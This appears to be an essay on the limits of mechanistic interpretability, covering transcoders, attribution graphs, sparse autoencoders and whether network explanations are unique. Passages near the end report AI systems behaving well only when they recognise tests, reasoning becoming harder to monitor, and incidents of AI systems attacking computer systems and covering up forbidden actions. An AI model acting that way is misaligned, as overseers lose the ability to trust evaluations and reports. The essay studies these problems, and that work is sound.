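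Shorter paths in a graph are an improvement only if they match the model's actual computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The graph from cross-layer transcoders reduced this chain to features in the first layer. This is a useful simplification if the seven steps only repeated the same information. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, and the shorter one left this out.

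*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a report on a one-week research project, describes a worse case in a toy network whose steps the researchers knew. A cross-layer transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps and still give the right outputs. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this substitution. Some of the 61% may therefore run along paths that the model does not use.

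People also read pruned graphs, which explain less than the full ones. When the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Default pruning left 55 nodes and lowered completeness to 0.70.

### An exact match with parts missing

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had chosen prompts that the original got right without being very confident. Small errors in early layers can also add up, because they change what later layers receive.

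To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a "local" replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes adding the transcoder's reconstruction error back in, which restores the original MLP outputs. On that prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model.

This match is not evidence that the features are good. If the dictionary were empty, the reconstruction would be zero and the error would be the entire MLP output, so adding the error back would still reproduce the model perfectly without explaining anything. An error node is a list of numbers copied from the original model. Researchers know the numbers and their effect in the graph, but not what they represent or which earlier features produced them.

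This can hide the behaviour researchers want to understand. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active when the reply began, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised that the request was harmful. This did not surprise them, because the transcoder had seen little text of this kind. But people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose.

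The match also holds only while the activations stay the same. If we suppress a feature in the original model, the activations in later layers change, and so would the transcoder's errors, but the local replacement model keeps the old errors. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). Over more layers, the effects differed much more.

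The graphs did better at predicting which features matter to which others. The strength of influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. That correlation is high enough for the graphs to suggest experiments, but researchers still have to run them.

### Omissions that leave no error node

Attribution graphs take the original model's attention patterns as given and do not explain them. This gap is not counted as an error, so the replacement score of 0.61 does not reflect it.

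Sometimes most of what needs explaining is why a model attended to a particular part of the text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later broke off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". Their attribution graph showed that the earlier "Sally" led to this output, but not that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question. The model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that was active on the text just after "(B)", but the graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers then found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these played a crucial part. They suspect that attention uses these features to find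 the right option, but have not established how.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model confidently invented an answer, we would need to know what kept those features inactive, but a standard graph does not include them.

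Wrong or vague labels do not count as errors either. The researchers found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but no feature was active for all twelve. A feature labelled "say during" therefore represents something narrower than its label. In another case, they thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of numbers below 100, but there is no complete list of inputs for testing a feature that seems to represent deception.

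Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. This estimate may be lower than the other figures because a person who judges whether a graph is satisfying can take all these omissions into account. We can't be sure, since the replacement score comes from a different model. Shi and colleagues note that the estimate is the research team's own judgement, and that the team called it difficult to quantify precisely. Even for the successful prompts, the team's accounts were partial.

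Anthropic produced both the replacement score and the one-quarter estimate using its own models. Outside groups have since tried the method, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire.

### Small parts with large effects

Variance is a poor guide to what matters for behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the most variance in one layer had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. An ordinary autoencoder still used 593 features to describe that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's behaviour used two.

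Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite case, in which a small part of the activations had a large effect. Their study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July, mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study's tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a slight change to an activation would affect the scores of all tokens, at that position and later in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives each token a direction that tends to make the model say that token at some point, though not necessarily next.

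There are more token directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could rebuild almost any activation. The researchers therefore allowed only a few at a time, and called the activations that can be built this way the J-space.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model said "Rugby" instead of "Soccer". To compare the J-space with the rest of the activations, they built a representation of each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into the closest match from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The match accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the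 variance.

They repeated the swap with each part separately and counted how often the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers. A further experiment used questions with an unspoken middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Here the J-space part held about 10–15% of the variance, and the researchers counted only changes to the most likely answer:

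| What the researchers swapped | New concept in the top five | Answer to the two-step question changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the rest had even a small effect mostly because later layers used it to put the concept back into the J-space.

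Two features of the naming experiment make its result less surprising. The researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on what the model says, so we would expect them to affect which word it names. They also scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. In an ordinary activation, a part with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the rest, so the experiment may exaggerate how much that part normally contributes. The two-step questions are better evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning, because the model never says the middle step, "spider". Swapping the middle step also took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the direction for "spider" was not just a hidden representation of the answer "8".

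The rest of the activations also affects behaviour, however. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language a passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. It must have used some other representation of the language for these tasks. The importance of a given part of the activations therefore depends on which behaviour we want to explain.

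If these results are right, an autoencoder could rebuild more than 90% of a concept's variance and still miss the part that determines the model's answer. Shi and colleagues note that the study did not test whether existing autoencoders miss it. They also caution that the study is self-published and uses proprietary models, and they found no independent replication. Outsiders can still try the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

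## Is the unexplained remainder a limit in principle or unfinished work?

For Gemma 2 9B, the curve of error against dictionary size levels off at 18.6% unexplained. This floor could mean that part of the model can never be analysed, or that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool for that part. If the remainder is unfinished work, it should shrink when researchers use better tools or divide the network into different parts. A limit in principle should persist whichever method they use, or follow from a theorem.

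A limit in principle and unfinished work are hard to tell apart in practice. Several methods can fail in the same way because they share an assumption, for example that only a few features are active at once. A method can also match the model exactly and explain nothing, as a local replacement model with an empty dictionary does.

### Errors that come from the tool

In the toy layer with three neurons, the features left (1, −1/3, −1/3) of the activations (3, 1, 1) unexplained. A larger dictionary would not have helped, because the dictionary already contained every feature the layer used. The error arose because the method read each feature separately although their patterns overlap. Somebody who knew that only "rabbit" (at strength *r*) and "habit" (at strength *h*) were active could have solved two equations instead:

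*r* + *h* = 3 (from neuron 1)

*r* − *h* = 1 (from neurons 2 and 3)

This gives the true strengths, 2 and 1, and leaves no remainder.

The toy error also follows a rule. Whenever the method identifies both features as active, the error's first entry is a third of neuron 1's activation, and its second and third entries are minus a third of neuron 2's and neuron 3's activations. Researchers call an error like this linearly predictable, because they can calculate it from weighted sums of the activations. When only "rabbit" is active, there is no error and the rule fails, so a linear prediction across all prompts would be only partly right.

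Engels and colleagues found something similar in real autoencoders. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error, and predicted the error's size even better. They suggest that the predictable half includes features the dictionary has not learned but a larger one could. The other half seemed to contain fewer such features and stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, which would help to explain the floor. The autoencoder itself may introduce some of this remaining error, as in the toy layer.

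If the unexplained error comes from how the features are read, a better way of reading them should reduce it. Engels and colleagues searched for the best combination of features for each activation, which lowered the unpredictable error only slightly. Using the features of earlier layers to predict the error helped more. Better reading therefore removes the error completely in the toy layer but does little in a real model, and nobody yet knows what most of the remaining error consists of.

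Another way to reduce the error is to narrow the subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers instead of general text. These explained up to 20% more of the variance than general autoencoders and left less error that could be predicted linearly. We would expect this if part of the remainder consists of rare features that a general autoencoder has no room for. Narrowing the subject is less helpful for finding out whether a model is hiding something, because what it hides could concern any subject.

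### Dividing the network into different parts

A sparse autoencoder describes activations with straight directions, but some of what networks represent is curved. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* (2026) gives the example of the days of the week and the months of the year, which form loops. If a dictionary describes the points on a circle with one active feature at a time, four evenly spaced directions leave an average of 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5% and sixteen leave 1.3%. Two coordinates, like the cosine and sine in the network that adds modulo 113, describe every point exactly. A researcher who tried only larger dictionaries would always find some error left, and might mistake the effect of a poor choice of parts for a limit in principle.

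Omar Claflin, an independent researcher, proposes a different omission in *Feature Integration Spaces*. Claflin suggests that networks encode how features combine as well as which features are present, which would explain why autoencoder features can still mix concepts even when they reconstruct the activations accurately.

Researchers could also go back to using neurons instead of autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and they use neurons to trace circuits. Neurons are the network's own parts, so describing an MLP with them leaves no reconstruction error. In the toy layer, the list (3, 1, 1) is a complete description, but we still wouldn't know what an activation of 3 in neuron 1 means.

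Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a language model with 67 million weights and found a stable number of parts. This is encouraging because larger autoencoders tend to produce more features, and often split old ones, which makes it hard to say how many the network really has.

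The parts do not yet pass the hardest test, adversarial ablation. If an input doesn't need certain parts, removing any combination of them should not change the output. An adversarial ablation searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that such ablations still broke their decomposition. This can happen if, for example, two supposedly unneeded parts contribute 5 and −5 to the same total. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the total by 5. The model is also small, with less than a hundredth as many weights as Gemma 2 9B.

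### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

Nick Cammarata helped spread the idea that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. On 15 October 2026, in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and others had misread the evidence. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a snail's shell.

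In an essay that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata says he thinks a neuron usually starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", some scrambled web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found more "pr" words.

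In the toy layer, neuron 1 rises for both "rabbit" and "habit". Cammarata would ask what the two words have in common instead of attributing this to superposition, and would notice that they rhyme. Neuron 2 rises for "rabbit" and "green", which have no such obvious link, so it would be a better test of his view.

His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. A neuron in this model can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones, that another 7% have two related functions, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. The model has about 3.3 million poles, so roughly 65,000 to 130,000 are not yet understood.

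Some readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from Cammarata's work at OpenAI in 2023. Mowshowitz objects that the two figures are not comparable. The older figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model with 307,200 neurons. When Cammarata returned to that model, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase from 1.7%.

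However, the standard for explaining a neuron also changed. In 2023, one AI model wrote an explanation of a neuron and another used it to predict the neuron's activations. This is a stricter test than asking whether the neuron has one main meaning, because a correct but vague explanation will predict badly. An older count shows how much the choice of test matters. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary transformer. Changing the neurons' activation function raised this to 60%, but may have made other features harder to find.

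Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda still sees several of the examples in Cammarata's essay as mixtures. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the famous neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. Whether the neuron has one meaning or two depends on how a single meaning is defined.

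Themes are also easy to find after the fact. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then reveals that all of them come from Italy. The example is meant to show that an apparent jumble can make sense, but a determined reader could probably link almost any five things. A better test would be to choose the theme first and then predict which new examples will leave the neuron inactive. The V-shape account does fairly well on this test because round shapes reduce the neuron's activation.

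Nanda also worries that, even if every label is right, neurons might do something different in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and an audit of single neurons doesn't examine how any pair works together. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and IBTimes UK reports that a technical companion paper is still to come. If the figures hold up, they will show that much of the apparent disorder in neurons came from unfinished work, but they won't establish how much of a model's behaviour the labels explain.

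### Arguments for a limit

Several leading researchers have expected a more permanent obstacle. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah, a founder of the field, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying in 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he doubted anyone would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks. These are informed expectations, and others have offered more specific arguments.

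Some components of the activations are dense, meaning they are active on a large share of all text. Sparse autoencoders are designed to avoid such features but still learn some. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions these features occupy and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Hardly any new dense features appeared, which suggests that the density comes from the model rather than from training the autoencoder.

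A method that requires sparsity will therefore probably always handle part of the activations badly. But many of the dense features in the same study had identifiable functions, such as tracking position in the text. This is evidence that sparse descriptions are limited, but other kinds of description exist.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove that many circuit-discovery tasks belong to a large family of hard problems, including timetabling, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. One such task is finding the smallest set of neurons that is enough to produce a network's output for a given input. Checking one set is quick, but a network with only 40 neurons has over a trillion sets. For many of the tasks, accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty.

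The conclusion that no fast method exists assumes that problems of this family have no fast general solution, which most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The theorems concern multi-layer perceptrons, and they rule out only a method that works quickly on every possible network. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, just as schools produce timetables every year even though timetabling is hard in general.

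The theorems also limit the search for an explanation, but they don't show that none exists. There are finitely many sets of neurons, so a smallest sufficient set always exists, and a researcher might guess it. Less ambitious searches are easy. If we remove neurons one at a time until the output first changes, then put the last one back, we have a sufficient set with at least one neuron that it needs. This takes at most 40 removals in the small network, though the set may be far from the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some such tasks are tractable.

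Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that it may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation that a person could grasp. As plain text, a terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages.

Mathematics gives some support to the view that the remainder is a limit in principle. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings of digits, so fewer than one in a thousand binary strings can be shortened by more than ten digits. But most possible strings have no pattern, while training gives a network's weights a great deal of structure. One network trained to add modulo 113 has over 200,000 weights, and a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what it does.

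A language model is harder to compress because it has learned so many unconnected facts. If it can name every London borough, a full account of what it has learned has to include the list. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore probably right that nobody could hold a complete account of a large model in mind. People may still be able to understand it piece by piece, just as a lawyer can usually explain why a particular case came out as it did, even though no one has read every statute.

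Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans could understand everything important that a network does. They regard this as a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability, though they do not claim to have proved it. If "important" covers only the causes of particular outputs, the principle could hold even for a model too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

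The size of the whole matters more when researchers want guarantees. To show that a model will never deceive its users, they would have to rule out every mechanism that could lead to deception, including combinations like Nanda's pointed objects and socks. They might do this with a computer-checked proof, but then a human would understand the conclusion without understanding every step.

### Why two laboratories changed their aim

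Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic developed many of the methods for reverse-engineering language models, but both teams have since moved away from complete reverse-engineering as their main goal.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing methods struggled with long chains of reasoning and with agents that use tools. Dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, left a large error that showed "no signs of going away". Networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes interventions harder to interpret.

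The team also put enough probability on artificial general intelligence arriving within two to five years to favour work that would produce results in that time. It now chooses a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first and measures whether they help.

The team's favourite example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests was 0%, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. In the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concluded that the search for near-complete understanding had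 contributed nothing to this success.

The team wrote that it could not rule out more ambitious goals working with enough time and investment, so none of this amounts to a claim of impossibility. Nanda had sounded more pessimistic in a July 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. His view is a forecast based on experience, so later experience could change it.

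A year later, Anthropic's team described its own change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

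One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites the need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reasons concern urgency, so they would still apply even if complete reverse-engineering were certain to succeed in twenty years.

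Other researchers still pursue the original aim, including Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, according to the *Reverse engineering* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of safety research. The case for their work is that someone who understood a model's algorithm could predict its behaviour in new situations and audit it with much more confidence. Successful interventions in familiar situations don't provide that assurance.

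*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the new approach will displace understanding as a goal. Methods that look inside a model require a lot of resources, and if researchers judge them only by whether they beat less demanding methods on a practical task, they will keep only the methods that win. This is a real danger, but Google DeepMind's team has a partial answer, which is that a practical task can itself test understanding, as audits for hidden objectives do.

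Cammarata goes further and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, much as each answer in a crossword supplies letters for the others. If he is right, trying to explain only "deception" is harder than trying to explain the whole network. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a crossword's setter makes sure that the answers fit together, and no one does this for a neural network.

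### From the remainder to irreducible intentionality

Someone who believes that intentionality resists physical explanation might see the remainder as support. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Interpretability methods leave part of what a model does unexplained.
2. Better methods will never remove all of this remainder.
3. So part of what the model does has no physical explanation.
4. The model's intentionality, if it has any, belongs to that part.

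The evidence for the second step is mixed, but even if it is true, the third step doesn't follow. In the toy layer, anyone can calculate the remainder and trace each number in it back through the multiplications that produced it. The same is true of every error node in a real attribution graph. Researchers can delete the error, run the model again and get exactly the output that the arithmetic gives. But they lack a description of the error that would help a person understand it.

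The arithmetic that produces a language model's output is known, so unexplained behaviour can't be due to an unknown cause. In contrast, if neuroscientists failed to explain part of somebody's behaviour, they might have missed a physical cause.

The fourth step also has a problem, because the remainder doesn't seem closely related to purposeful behaviour. Engels and colleagues used ordinary text to measure their floor. The hardness theorems cover networks that only evaluate logical formulas. Researchers later found that the step they could not at first explain in the pizza networks estimates the area under a curve.

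A more careful opponent of naturalism could give up the third step and claim only that some behaviour will never have a mechanistic account that people can follow. This might be true, and it could give us a practical reason to keep talking about what models believe and want, but it would not show that the behaviour involves anything beyond the mechanism. Forecasters likewise talk about fronts and storms, which are made of air, because nobody can follow every molecule.

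## Can two different explanations of the same network both be right?

Even with no unexplained remainder, researchers might end up with two conflicting explanations of how a network works, both of which fit everything it does. Quine described a similar situation in *Word and Object*. A linguist is trying to learn an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing at other rabbits, asking "Gavagai?" and noting whether people agree.

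They would agree just as often if "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at parts of it. The linguist could point at an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But he must first translate the words for "is the same as". If he takes them to mean "belongs to the same animal as", a "yes" fits the rabbit-part translation too. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. In his view, no fact determines which manual is correct.

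The blogger Milco, who says he knows little about the internals of language models, compares reverse-engineering a network to translating between languages. Researchers have an advantage over Quine's linguist, because they can change any part of the network and see what happens.

### A rock that runs a program

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that on a simple view of what computing is, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock lying in the sun warms slightly every second, so it passes through four different physical states in four seconds, *r*₁ to *r*₄. If A stands for "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and B for "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. If such a mapping were enough to count as computing, saying that a network computes something would tell us almost nothing about it.

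The usual reply is that the mapping must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If the program is supposed to stay in A when somebody presses a key, the rock should too, but nothing in the mapping ensures this. Chalmers replied this way in 1996. He also required the program's state to have several parts, each with its own physical counterpart, and these counterparts to affect one another as the program specifies.

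*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this reply more precise. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if we can match its states to the algorithm's so that a change to the network has the same effect as the matching change to the algorithm. The test resembles the experiment that replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers run the network on one input, record the activations they have matched to a variable in the algorithm, and insert them into a run on another input. The network's output should then match the algorithm's output when that variable is given the corresponding value.

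### Two readings of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such criteria leave only one explanation. The researchers trained very small networks to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the job alone. In one network, 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations.

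A circuit from another of their networks shows how two readings can fit equally well. It has two neurons in its second hidden layer, which we can call P and Q. The thresholds that Méloux and colleagues list for the various readings imply that the activations fall in these ranges:

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 | 0 |
| Different | below 0.151 | above 0.987 | 1 |
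| Both 1 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 | 0 |

To read a neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold above which it counts as "on". Two choices lead to different explanations:

- **The negating reading.** With a threshold of 0.151, P is on when the inputs are the same. With a threshold of 0.777, Q is on unless both inputs are 1. The output is 1 when P is off.
- **The copying reading.** With a threshold of 0.397, P is on when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.987, Q is on when the inputs differ. The output is 1 when Q is on.

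Both explanations give the right output for every input and fit the activations of every neuron, but they differ on whether the output depends on P or on Q.

Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of this circuit, but these come from only six ways of setting the thresholds. Readings with the same thresholds differ only in how a gate would respond to combinations of values that no input produces. The large totals therefore make the explanations seem more different than they are, although the negating and copying readings do conflict.

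An intervention could decide between them. Suppose we give the network the inputs 0 and 1, which produce the output 1, and then replace P's activation with the one it has when both inputs are 0. On the negating reading, P is now on and the output should change to 0. On the copying reading, the output should stay at 1 because Q has not changed. If we replace Q's activation instead, the predictions are reversed. Both readings could also be wrong, for instance if the output depends on the sum of contributions from P and Q.

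The test is relevant even though no input produces this combination of activations. Putnam's mapping fits everything the rock actually does, so to reject it we had to consider what the rock would have done in other circumstances. We should hold explanations of networks to the same standard, even if we only want to explain their ordinary behaviour.

However, interventions do not always rule out all but one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that passed the swapping test. In the network with 85 circuits, they tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

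The problem may be less severe in networks trained on more tasks. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four gates. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model, so nobody knows how many would pass the same tests.

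### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched an algorithm's variables directly to neurons. This often fails in trained networks because they spread information over many neurons, so researchers first translate the activations into new coordinates, for example by rotating them. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that needed only a rotation. Its input was two pairs of objects, and its output was "yes" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. After the rotation, the researchers could see that the network compared the objects in each pair and then compared the two results.

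Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for all finite texts.
2. Each layer keeps enough information to tell every input from every other.
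3. Each layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Under these conditions, the translation can identify the input from a layer's activations, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that make the later layers produce the right output. The match will then pass the swapping test no matter how the network normally reaches its answers, and we would credit the network with computation that the translation did.

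Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such translations in practice. They gave Pythia language models sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, so the correct next word is "Juana". A flexible translation matched a simple algorithm for this task almost perfectly to a model with 410 million weights at every stage of its training. It also matched the algorithm to two smaller models that never learned the task, and it worked perfectly on models whose weights were still random.

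A language model with random weights is about as unlikely to be solving this task as Putnam's rock is to be running a program. But here the mapping preserves causal relations, so requiring mappings to do so is not enough to answer Putnam. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger version of his argument. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion must also explain why some mappings are acceptable and others are not.

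### Dictionaries from random starting points

Sparse autoencoders can also give more than one account of the same activations. Their training starts from random numbers, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features" (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) as evidence that the results depend on this starting point.

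Two different dictionaries can both rebuild every activation in a layer exactly. For example, suppose a layer represents coloured shapes using four directions, all at right angles, for red, blue, square and circle. One dictionary has a feature for each direction, so a red square activates two features, each at strength 1. Another has features for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, so a red square activates only one feature, at strength √2.

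Training that penalises the total strength of the active features will favour the dictionary of combined features, because its total is 1.41 rather than 2. But if the next layer only uses the colour, a dictionary with a separate feature for red better explains what the network does, even though it describes the activations less economically.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores show that a dictionary contains the right features. In an easy case, using artificial activations in which every pattern was equally common, one autoencoder design found 99.9% of the patterns. When some patterns were much rarer than others, that design found only 43%. Three other designs found 7–9%, and almost all the patterns they found were among the most common. Yet all four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

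They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, but kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point. They scored how easy 200 of the features were to interpret much as OpenAI had scored neurons in 2023, with one AI model guessing from another's description which of 100 texts would activate a feature. Guessing at random would score 0.5. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90, and those whose directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.88. (The abstract gives 0.87 for the controls.)

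These directions were not entirely random, because each could turn by up to 37°, enough to give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature originally at right angles to it. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions did much worse at rebuilding the activations. In one design, the variance explained fell from 85% to 79% when the directions could move a little, and to 58% when they could not move at all. The completely fixed directions also did worse when researchers used features to change one fact about a city without changing others.

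On another test, however, the completely fixed directions did as well as ordinary ones. In both cases, the single most informative feature detected properties such as a text's sentiment with an accuracy of about 0.70. Each dictionary had more than 73,000 features, so some would probably correlate with a given property by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders in general. The results are a good reason not to treat an accurate description of a feature as evidence that the network uses it, a point Shi and colleagues also make. But the results don't show that a random dictionary explains a network as well as a trained one.

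### Which constraints single out one explanation?

Researchers can rule out many explanations by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. When Sutter and colleagues did this with their largest Pythia model, the match with the algorithm improved roughly as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. They were inclined to take this as evidence that the model encodes information linearly, but said they could not justify the inference formally.

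The way networks work partly justifies allowing only linear translations. Most parts of a network start by computing weighted sums of the activations they receive, so they can easily use information that lies along a straight direction. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in ways that no linear translation can reveal. This restriction also doesn't rule out every competing explanation, since the 159 matches in the XOR network used the neurons without translating them at all.

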